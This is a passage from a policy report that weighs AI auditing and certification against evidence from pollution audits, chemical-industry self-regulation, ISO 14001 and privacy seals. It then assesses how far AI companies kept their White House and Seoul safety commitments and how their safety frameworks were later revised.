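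According to ICAEW's summary, *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the roadmap identified problems with quality, skills, access to information and the speed of change in AI. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites a 2022 study in which only 37 per cent of people who said they worked in algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. An earlier UK government market study also found weak demand, partly because potential customers did not understand AI's risks or what assurance could do about them.

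These problems reinforce one another. Customers who cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one have little reason to pay more for the thorough one, so audit firms have little reason to hire better auditors. Officials could address this by certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods or accrediting whole firms. They decided to start by developing the profession. According to the roadmap, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), the market was too young to "develop generalisable requirements" for certifying firms. The government promised a consortium to develop the profession, a skills framework, work on auditors' access to information, and an £11 million innovation fund.

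Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a faster approach, in which the AI Security Institute would help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS, the national accreditation body, would certify the firms that meet them. Public buyers would then have a list of certified firms, which could also use their status to win private customers. The proposal would start with a narrow group of uses, which partly answers the concern that general requirements are premature. Ministers would have to widen the institute's role beyond security research.

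The roadmap has survived at least in part. The government's website now labels it as first published under the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, which does not mean it has been withdrawn. The promised consortium started in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Its tasks include a code for the profession and advice on how auditors should register or become certified, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri still treated the innovation fund as an existing measure. But the current government published its own AI plan in October, so the roadmap's remaining promises are better read as inherited policy than as firm commitments.

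### When the audited company pays

Better training will not help much if auditors have a reason to overlook what they find. Larkfield chooses and pays its certifier, and can switch to another when the certificate expires. A certifier that often refuses certificates may lose clients to a more lenient competitor. Careless companies may also be especially keen to buy a certificate, as a study of the TRUSTe privacy seal for websites found.

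ISO/IEC 42006 deals with part of this conflict. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. These rules stop it from assessing its own work, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. Defenders of this arrangement reply that a certifier has to protect its reputation and accreditation, which are worth more to it than any one client.

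Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a similar arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years, while the other 240 kept the usual one.

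| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a fee it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee |
| Checks on the auditor | Little independent checking | Technicians repeated a random sample of measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate reports, from the second year |

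Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the reformed one. Since their skills were the same in both, this suggests that the main problem was their incentives.

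The treatment affected plants' pollution as well as auditors' reports. Pollution in the treatment group fell by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, with the largest cuts at the plants that polluted most. The experiment could not establish how much each fix contributed, because the treatment plants received random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together.

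Repeat measurements would be the easiest of these fixes to copy in schemes that certify AI products. An accreditation body could retest a random sample of certified tools, using cases that neither the developer nor the certifier had seen, and publish how often each certifier missed a failure. A management-system audit doesn't produce a single measurement to repeat, but a second team could examine the same records and compare its findings with the first team's.

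Random assignment and central payment would be harder to introduce. Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit, so they could not escape a strict auditor by leaving the scheme. If a voluntary AI scheme assigned Larkfield a strict certifier, the company could withdraw its application or choose another scheme. A government department or a large employer could prevent this by buying only ranking tools certified by an assigned certifier.

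## Why would a developer comply, and what happened in other industries?

A company such as Larkfield has little reason to accept a strict auditor unless it gains something by passing the audit. Two simple models show when a certificate rewards careful companies and how large a fine must be to deter careless ones. The best field tests come from chemical plants, factories and websites, where researchers could compare members of voluntary schemes with non-members.

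### When a certificate identifies careful companies

Larkfield knows how thoroughly it tests its ranking tool, but an employer choosing between tools does not. According to signalling theory, a certificate tells the employer something only if careful companies find it worth the money and careless ones do not:

cost to careful companies < reward < cost to careless companies

Suppose a certificate would bring any seller €100,000 a year in extra profit, and the audit fee and paperwork cost €40,000. Larkfield already tests its tool, so it pays only the €40,000 and gains €60,000. Brackwell, an invented competitor, has never tested its tool. It would have to spend another €110,000 on tests and repairs to pass a thorough audit, bringing its total to €150,000. It would lose €50,000, so it does not apply. An employer can therefore infer that a certified seller is careful.

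If the auditors check only paperwork, Brackwell can write the same policies as Larkfield, skip the tests and still get a certificate. Each company then pays €40,000 for its certificate. If half of all sellers are careful, an employer who picks a certified seller has a 50 per cent chance of getting a careful one, the same as when picking at random.

A lax certificate can even be a sign of a less trustworthy company. If Larkfield's customers already trust it, a certificate might bring it only €30,000, while Brackwell, which has a poor reputation, would still gain €100,000. Only Brackwell would then apply. The scheme would attract the companies that buyers want to avoid, which economists call adverse selection.

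A larger reward can also change conduct. If a certificate with a thorough audit were worth €200,000, Brackwell would earn €50,000 by paying for the tests, and both sellers would be careful. Potoski and Prakash (2005) use club theory to explain this effect in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*. They describe a voluntary scheme as a club whose members pay for something that benefits the public, such as cleaner air, and in return share a good reputation that non-members cannot use. The scheme works if that reputation is valuable enough to make members do more than they would have done alone. But a member that skips the work gets the same reputation for less money, so the club needs a way to catch such members.

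### When a fine deters

A company guided by money alone obeys a law if:

cost of complying < penalty × chance of being caught

Suppose the law requires tests that would cost Brackwell €200,000 a year.

| Fine | Chance of being caught in a year | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | 1% | €100,000 | Break the law |
| €2 million | 20% | €400,000 | Obey |

The larger fine deters less. With a 1 per cent chance of being caught, a developer would expect to save money by complying only if the fine exceeded €20 million.

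Thorough inspections can be rare. Between 1996 and 1998, US officials inspected fewer than 1 per cent of 122,226 large regulated facilities for all three types of pollution (air, water and land), according to figures that Potoski and Prakash cite. Narrower inspections were much more common. The major air polluters in their own sample averaged about two inspections each over 1995 and 1996. A company's chance of being caught therefore depends on what inspectors look for as well as how often they visit.

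Legislators cannot always make up for rare inspections with large fines, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If Brackwell is worth €3 million, a 1 per cent chance of a €10 million fine costs it only €30,000 on average. Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* examines a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Toxic emissions from those subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 per cent, apparently because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* reports that strict liability, under which polluters pay even if they were not negligent, made toxic releases rarer and less severe. But small firms, which had less to lose, may have specialised in riskier processes.

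The model also assumes that companies know the law. Potoski and Prakash point out that some companies break rules out of ignorance, and a company that does not know a rule exists will not weigh the fine for breaking it.

### Customers, insurers and a shared reputation

Companies also have motives that neither formula covers. Customers can require certification, as Ford did when it made its suppliers certify to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that some ethical investment funds favoured companies that adopted their trade association's standards. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran add that safer plants can save on insurance and liability, and that staff themselves want to avoid injury.

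Governments can add their own rewards and threats. Mexican companies with a "clean" certificate can in effect delay inspections and possible fines, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011). Regulators in Japan and Europe have threatened stricter rules to encourage companies to join voluntary programmes.

Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's favourable rating fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people polled did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore suffer or face stricter laws because of a careless one's accident. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

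Companies that share a reputation have a reason to police one another, but each is also tempted to leave the policing to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry. A company that saves money by cutting corners therefore suffers only part of the damage.

An industry can also improve its reputation without changing its conduct. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that accidents at one US chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. The companies got the protection they wanted, but this doesn't show that the public got cleaner air. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can help its members by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

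### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none during the programme's first decade.

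Outsiders had trouble finding out whether members followed the codes. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe a test by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation. The group telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. About 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

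King and Lenox measured the programme's effect on pollution at 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, using the emissions that US plants must report by law. Their data ran from 1987 to 1996, covering years before and after the programme began. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than non-members, and they then cleaned up more slowly. After 1990, the annual rate at which companies cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

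The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When the researchers compared each company with its own earlier record, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. But this method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

### How self-selection misleads

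Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, and the reasons for their choice can also affect their results. This self-selection can make a useless programme look good or a useful one look bad. The following figures are invented and show accidents per 100 plants.

| Who joins | Members without the programme | Members with it | Non-members | What a simple comparison suggests | What the programme did |
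|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 5 | 5 | 10 | It halved accidents | Nothing |
| Troubled companies | 20 | 15 | 10 | It raised accidents by half | It prevented a quarter of them |

The American Chemistry Council reports that its members' employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. Even if this is true, it may be weak evidence that Responsible Care improved safety, because companies with safer plants may have been more likely to join or stay.

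Economists try to solve this problem with an instrument, something that affects whether a company joins but has no other effect on the result. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used the characteristics of a company's other plants. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey may lead its owner to join, and membership then covers the owner's plant in Louisiana, where there was no such pressure. The method fails if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey spreads to Louisiana, because the instrument would then affect pollution there other than through membership.

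Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so an effect of that size would cancel about four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size, and found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only some of its calculations. None of these results supports the claim that the programme reduced pollution.

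The results for accidents are different. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, plants in Responsible Care had accidents in 1.59 per cent of plant-years (one plant observed for one year), compared with 1.12 per cent for other plants. After correcting for self-selection, they estimated that the programme had reduced members' accidents by 69 per cent. Members could still have had the higher raw rate if companies with worse safety problems were more likely to join.

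This estimate deserves caution because it was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard. It also implies that, without the programme, members would have had accidents in 4.31 per cent of plant-years, almost four times the actual rate among non-members. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. The programme may have helped only at the start, or other companies may have caught up.

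Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents cost a company money, and managers can prevent many of them with closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment. The law also did not limit some of the pollutants, so a company could release them without paying for the harm.

From 2005, Responsible Care required outside auditors to certify members' management systems, as critics had asked, but this made no measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no clear average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

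One likely reason is that the programme the auditors were checking no longer required much beyond the law. The trade magazine Quality Digest reports that 87 per cent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 per cent did by 2002, because the law had come to require most of the same things. The auditors also certified management systems rather than emissions.

### ISO 14001

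ISO 14001 also covers management systems, but studies of it have found better results. A plant that adopts the standard reviews its environmental practices, assigns responsibilities and plans how to correct problems. ISO strongly encourages outside audits but doesn't require them, and certified plants undergo one every year. In the early 2000s, setting up the system and paying for the first audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant.

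In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared emissions at more than 3,000 US plants. Certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for past emissions, past violations and self-selection.

Their companion study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, looked at compliance with clean air laws at 3,709 plants, 151 of them certified. It estimated that certification reduced the share of time a plant spent in breach by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months over two years. This is a large effect, since the average plant was in breach 11.4 per cent of the time. But the estimate is imprecise because so few plants were certified, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points.

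Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits caught plants that were cutting corners, and that the management system helped others notice rules they were breaking by accident. They had no direct evidence for either explanation. The standard's reputation may also have given plants a reason to make an effort. All nine environmental regulators they interviewed saw the standard as a sign of some commitment, and one called it the "gold standard" of its kind.

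Other researchers are less convinced. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) lists studies on both sides, including a sceptical 2005 paper by King, Lenox and Terlaak. Li and colleagues also cite Toffel's finding that ISO 14001 did more for plants that adopted it early. Results from a standard's first years may therefore overstate its effect once it becomes routine.

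### TRUSTe

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up for emails, installed downloads and recorded any spam or spyware. He disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board.

| Sites | Number rated | Untrustworthy |
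|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites. Because complex sites can fail automated tests in more ways, Edelman also compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms, and those with the seal still did worse.

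TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. It earned a fee only when it certified a site. Edelman estimated that none of its first 28 members were untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006, although he had to judge past members by their later behaviour.

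BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for sites without its seal. That difference was too small to be statistically significant. The strict approach attracted few customers, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when it closed the scheme to new applicants.

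In its reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Those changes may have improved some sites' privacy policies, which SiteAdvisor did not assess. But they do not rebut Edelman's comparison, because a site can improve and still be worse than the average site without a seal.

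Self-selection is a problem for studies of whether a scheme changes conduct, but not for Edelman's main finding. The study shows whether sites with the seal are safer, whatever the reason, which is what a visitor needs to know when deciding whether to trust a site. It does not show that the seal made any site worse.

### What the more successful programmes had in common

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes have impartial checks, pressure from campaigners or a threat of government regulation, and a forum for revising the rules. The main example he and Lenox contrast with Responsible Care is the nuclear industry. US nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the scholar Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which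 Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", stood behind the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

| Programme | Outside checks | Consequences of failing | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Expulsion, never used in the first decade | No reduction in pollution; possibly fewer accidents |
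| Responsible Care from 2005 | Audits of management systems | Loss of a certificate that membership required | No clear further effect |
| ISO 14001 | Yearly audits of certified plants | Weak | Lower emissions and fewer breaches in some studies |
| TRUSTe | Few | Two certificates revoked in ten years | Certified sites less trustworthy |
| Nuclear institute | A government regulator behind the industry's own | A possible shutdown | Lower accident risk, according to a case study |

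Outside audits appear to help, but Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests they are not enough on their own. Auditors also need a reason to report what they find, as the experiment in Gujarat showed, and a standard that requires more than companies already do. The evidence for expulsion is mostly indirect. Two programmes that rarely expelled members did badly, but none of the five did so often enough to show the effect of expulsion.

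The nuclear case is the best evidence that a credible threat of law matters, but nearly every operator joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. *Policing pollution*, the Criminology Research Council's Australian study of Responsible Care, adds a theoretical reason to expect such a threat to matter: most companies may be willing to comply only if someone forces the few free riders to do the same.

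Government sponsorship does not guarantee that a voluntary programme will succeed. The US Environmental Protection Agency ran one called 33/50 to reduce releases of certain toxic chemicals. Li and colleagues cite four studies that found it effective and three that did not.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

AI developers' pledges are much like early Responsible Care. Companies choose many of their own targets and mostly check themselves, and one developer's accident could damage them all. If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right about why accidents fell and pollution did not, pledges should work best where a failure is expensive for the developer. A company already has reason to stop thieves from copying its most valuable model, but it has much less reason to spend money preventing unfair rejections, because the applicants bear the harm.

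Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few, so they can more easily watch one another. But regulation shielded the nuclear operators from much competition, while an AI developer that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a rival that does not.

ISO 14001 is the closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001, since both certify management systems. The favourable studies of ISO 14001 covered plants that already had to obey clean air laws, and one of their main findings was better compliance with those laws. ISO/IEC 42001 might likewise help a company meet its existing legal duties. The studies give less reason to expect it to help much where no such duties exist.

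Nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. They had ten years of data on thousands of plants, all of which had to report the same chemicals to the government whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. They wrote that such a study would be "almost impossible" in many other industries. Only 16 developers signed the Seoul commitments, so the same statistical methods could detect only a very large effect. Their products also change within months, and a developer that looks harder for failures will report more of them. To compare signatories with other companies, researchers would need both groups to record the same kinds of incident in the same way, starting before the pledge.

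## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have been better at keeping promises to publish a document than at keeping promises that require sacrifices or are hard for outsiders to check. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, but four leading developers have since weakened their pledges to pause dangerous work. For many other promises, companies have published too little for outsiders to tell whether they kept them.

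### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done against 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied from the text of the eight commitments. The commitment to protect model weights (the numbers inside a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) became three indicators: storing the weights securely, watching for insider threats, and limiting which staff have access.

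A company earned a point if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest with their co-authors. Many of the disagreements arose because the commitments don't specify what would count as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy".

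The average score was 53 per cent, though Wang and colleagues gave it as 52 per cent in the abstract they published in October 2025. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with four points (13 per cent), but it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | An example of what it asks for | Average score |
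|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Mark audio and images made by AI | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Advance privacy and protect children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Attack the company's own models to find dangerous abilities | 35% |
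| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Reports from outsiders | Reward people who find flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Protect the weights from theft | 17% |

The score for watermarking is misleadingly high because eight of the companies had no models that produce audio or images and so received full marks. Leaving out their watermarking scores lowers the overall average to about 50 per cent. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining an AI safety forum, because they belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency.

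Other points were much harder to earn. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger the commitment lists, from biological weapons to discrimination. They were also the only two with agreements giving US government testers access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the model weights commitment. The paper's results section gives an average of 23 per cent for this commitment instead of 17 per cent. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the score table but is listed among the zeros in the text.

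### Why a zero may mean silence

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored badly. For example, it might guard its model weights well but say little about how, because the details could help a thief.

Later evidence suggests that some companies had simply not disclosed what they were doing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that eight of 13 companies disclosed how they prevented theft of their models, and reported that the index had prompted some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different companies, and some may have improved their security between the studies. But companies can apparently disclose something about their security without giving away secrets. Even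 in the earlier study, at least one company had publicly met each of the three indicators on model weights.

A point can also overstate a company's compliance, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

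The study cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because the researchers scored companies only once, after they had signed, and did not score similar companies that never signed. The signatories would have earned some of the points anyway. For example, all 16 describe what their models can do, which helps sell the models.

Self-selection is a problem here, as it was in judging Responsible Care. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. The first group had two months longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report publicly six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they would have done without it.

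### The Seoul commitments and the spread of safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already made commitments to the White House. The signatories promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, keeps a list of the results. The table shows those results as of December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

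| Status | Signed in Seoul | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarised its existing practices but did not set out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers only AI that runs on devices. xAI met the deadline with a document that METR still labelled a draft in March 2025. The six companies that still had no framework in December were already missing from the list in March. Companies that missed the deadline therefore tended not to publish at all.

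Little seems to have changed since. Zhu (2026) still counted twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026 in *Silent Revision*. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no framework, and they urged Mistral to publish a full one.

Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for models that could help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat reach the "Critical" threshold and need safeguards even during development.

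Some frameworks commit companies to much less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework has none of these. It concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory output, and it specifies no test result that an outsider could use to show that the company must stop.

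### How companies revise their frameworks

A company can publish a framework as promised and weaken it later. Studies that score a single version of each framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* mostly did, can miss this. Zhu therefore collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven developers. The comparison covered 710 commitments, including those added in the later versions.

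Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covers, who must act, what triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. Replacing "will" with "may" counts, but tidying up a sentence does not. Zhu then asked whether a reader would learn of each material change from only the company's own account of the revision, such as an announcement or a list of changes.

Suppose a company removes from its framework a promise to have outsiders test every model. The change is announced if the company writes in its list of changes that outside testing is now optional, partly announced if it writes only that it has updated its testing commitments, and silent if it doesn't mention testing in the list.

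Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account. They contained 392 material changes.

| What a reader could learn from the company's account | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment, or commitments of its kind, had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| That something of this kind had changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Companies failed to disclose 64 per cent of the changes under the strict test, which requires a full announcement, and 30 per cent under the lenient test, which accepts a partial one. The lenient test may be enough for a reader who wants the general direction of a revision. An auditor checking a particular promise needs the strict test, because after a partial announcement the auditor still has to compare the old and new texts to find the change.

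Both rates exclude xAI's four revisions, which contained 88 material changes and for which xAI published no account. Counting all of these changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71 per cent and the lenient rate to about 43 per cent. The rates also exclude five Anthropic revisions, which Zhu treats as fully disclosed because Anthropic published redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit.

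Anthropic did not publish a redline showing what changed in version 3.0, the largest revision of its policy, and fully announced only 28 of the 86 material changes. According to METR's *Published company policies*, version 3.0 came out in February 2026 and Anthropic has issued four more versions since. Readers who rely on the policy therefore have to check it for changes every few months.

### How many of the changes weakened a commitment

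Zhu also found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere, for example to a companion document. The rest strengthened it.

The 75 per cent figure excludes the 173 commitments that were new in the later versions, a third of which came from one revision by Meta in 2026. If additions count as changes, weakenings make up about 48 per cent of the total. Of all the commitments in the earlier versions, about 43 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved, 14 per cent became stronger, and the rest stayed materially the same.

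The companies loosened old promises far more often than they tightened them, but they also made many new ones. Counting these changes cannot show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because several new promises to publish reports may not make up for one lost promise to halt a release. Weakening a promise also does not always reduce safety, since companies wrote the early frameworks with little experience and some commitments may have been unworkable.

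Under the strict test, companies failed to disclose 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a promise and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write accounts of the changes may be keener to describe what is new.

The study's main weakness is that AI models did much of the coding. Claude models made the first pass, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. No other person coded the texts independently. Repeated runs of the same model gave closely matching results, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

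Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether companies had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates were 52 and 55 per cent, compared with Zhu's 58 per cent for the same sample. They classed 77 and 78 per cent of traced changes as weakenings, compared with Zhu's 85 per cent. The headline figures may therefore be several points too high, though the overall pattern held. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies studied, which is another reason for human coders to repeat the work. Zhu has released the materials they would need.

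### A threshold that lost its number

One of the changes concerns Google DeepMind's threshold for models that could speed up AI research. The wording went from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of progress to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". According to Zhu, Google DeepMind explained that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Under the old wording, an outsider could ask whether research was moving about twice as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024. The new wording has neither a number nor a fixed period for comparison. If AI doubles the pace of research over the next few years, someone could later treat that faster pace as part of the historical rate.

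There is a reasonable case for dropping the number. It was only an example, progress in research is hard to measure, and Google DeepMind could now decide that a model has crossed the threshold at less than double the old pace. But these reasons support more flexible thresholds, while the word "sharpened" would lead readers to expect more precise ones.

OpenAI made a similar change with even less explanation. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The later version has only a clause on outside evaluation, which leaves the decision to OpenAI. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentions this.

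### Transparency scores since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers much more than safety frameworks. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, risks and how customers use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just over 40 in 2025.

That fall in scores overstates the actual decline, because the researchers rewrote the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones, making some stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

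The set of companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49. That figure is still not directly comparable with the 2024 average, because five of the 14 companies in the 2024 index were no longer included.

Results for individual companies suggest that some of the decline was real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, while IBM and Writer scored higher, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

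A company's score also depends on how much it cooperates. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to write a report on their own practices, but only 30 per cent did so in 2025. For six companies that did not, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers searched public documents, so they may have missed information that the companies could easily have supplied.

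Companies that signed the EU's code of practice (counting xAI, which signed only part of it) scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that did not. Wan and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the code, because the code came out midway through their work and the EU could not yet impose fines. Much of the gap also comes from IBM, a signatory that scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about four points. The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest, so there are no later scores to show whether the code has had an effect.

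### The AI Safety Index and the pledges to pause

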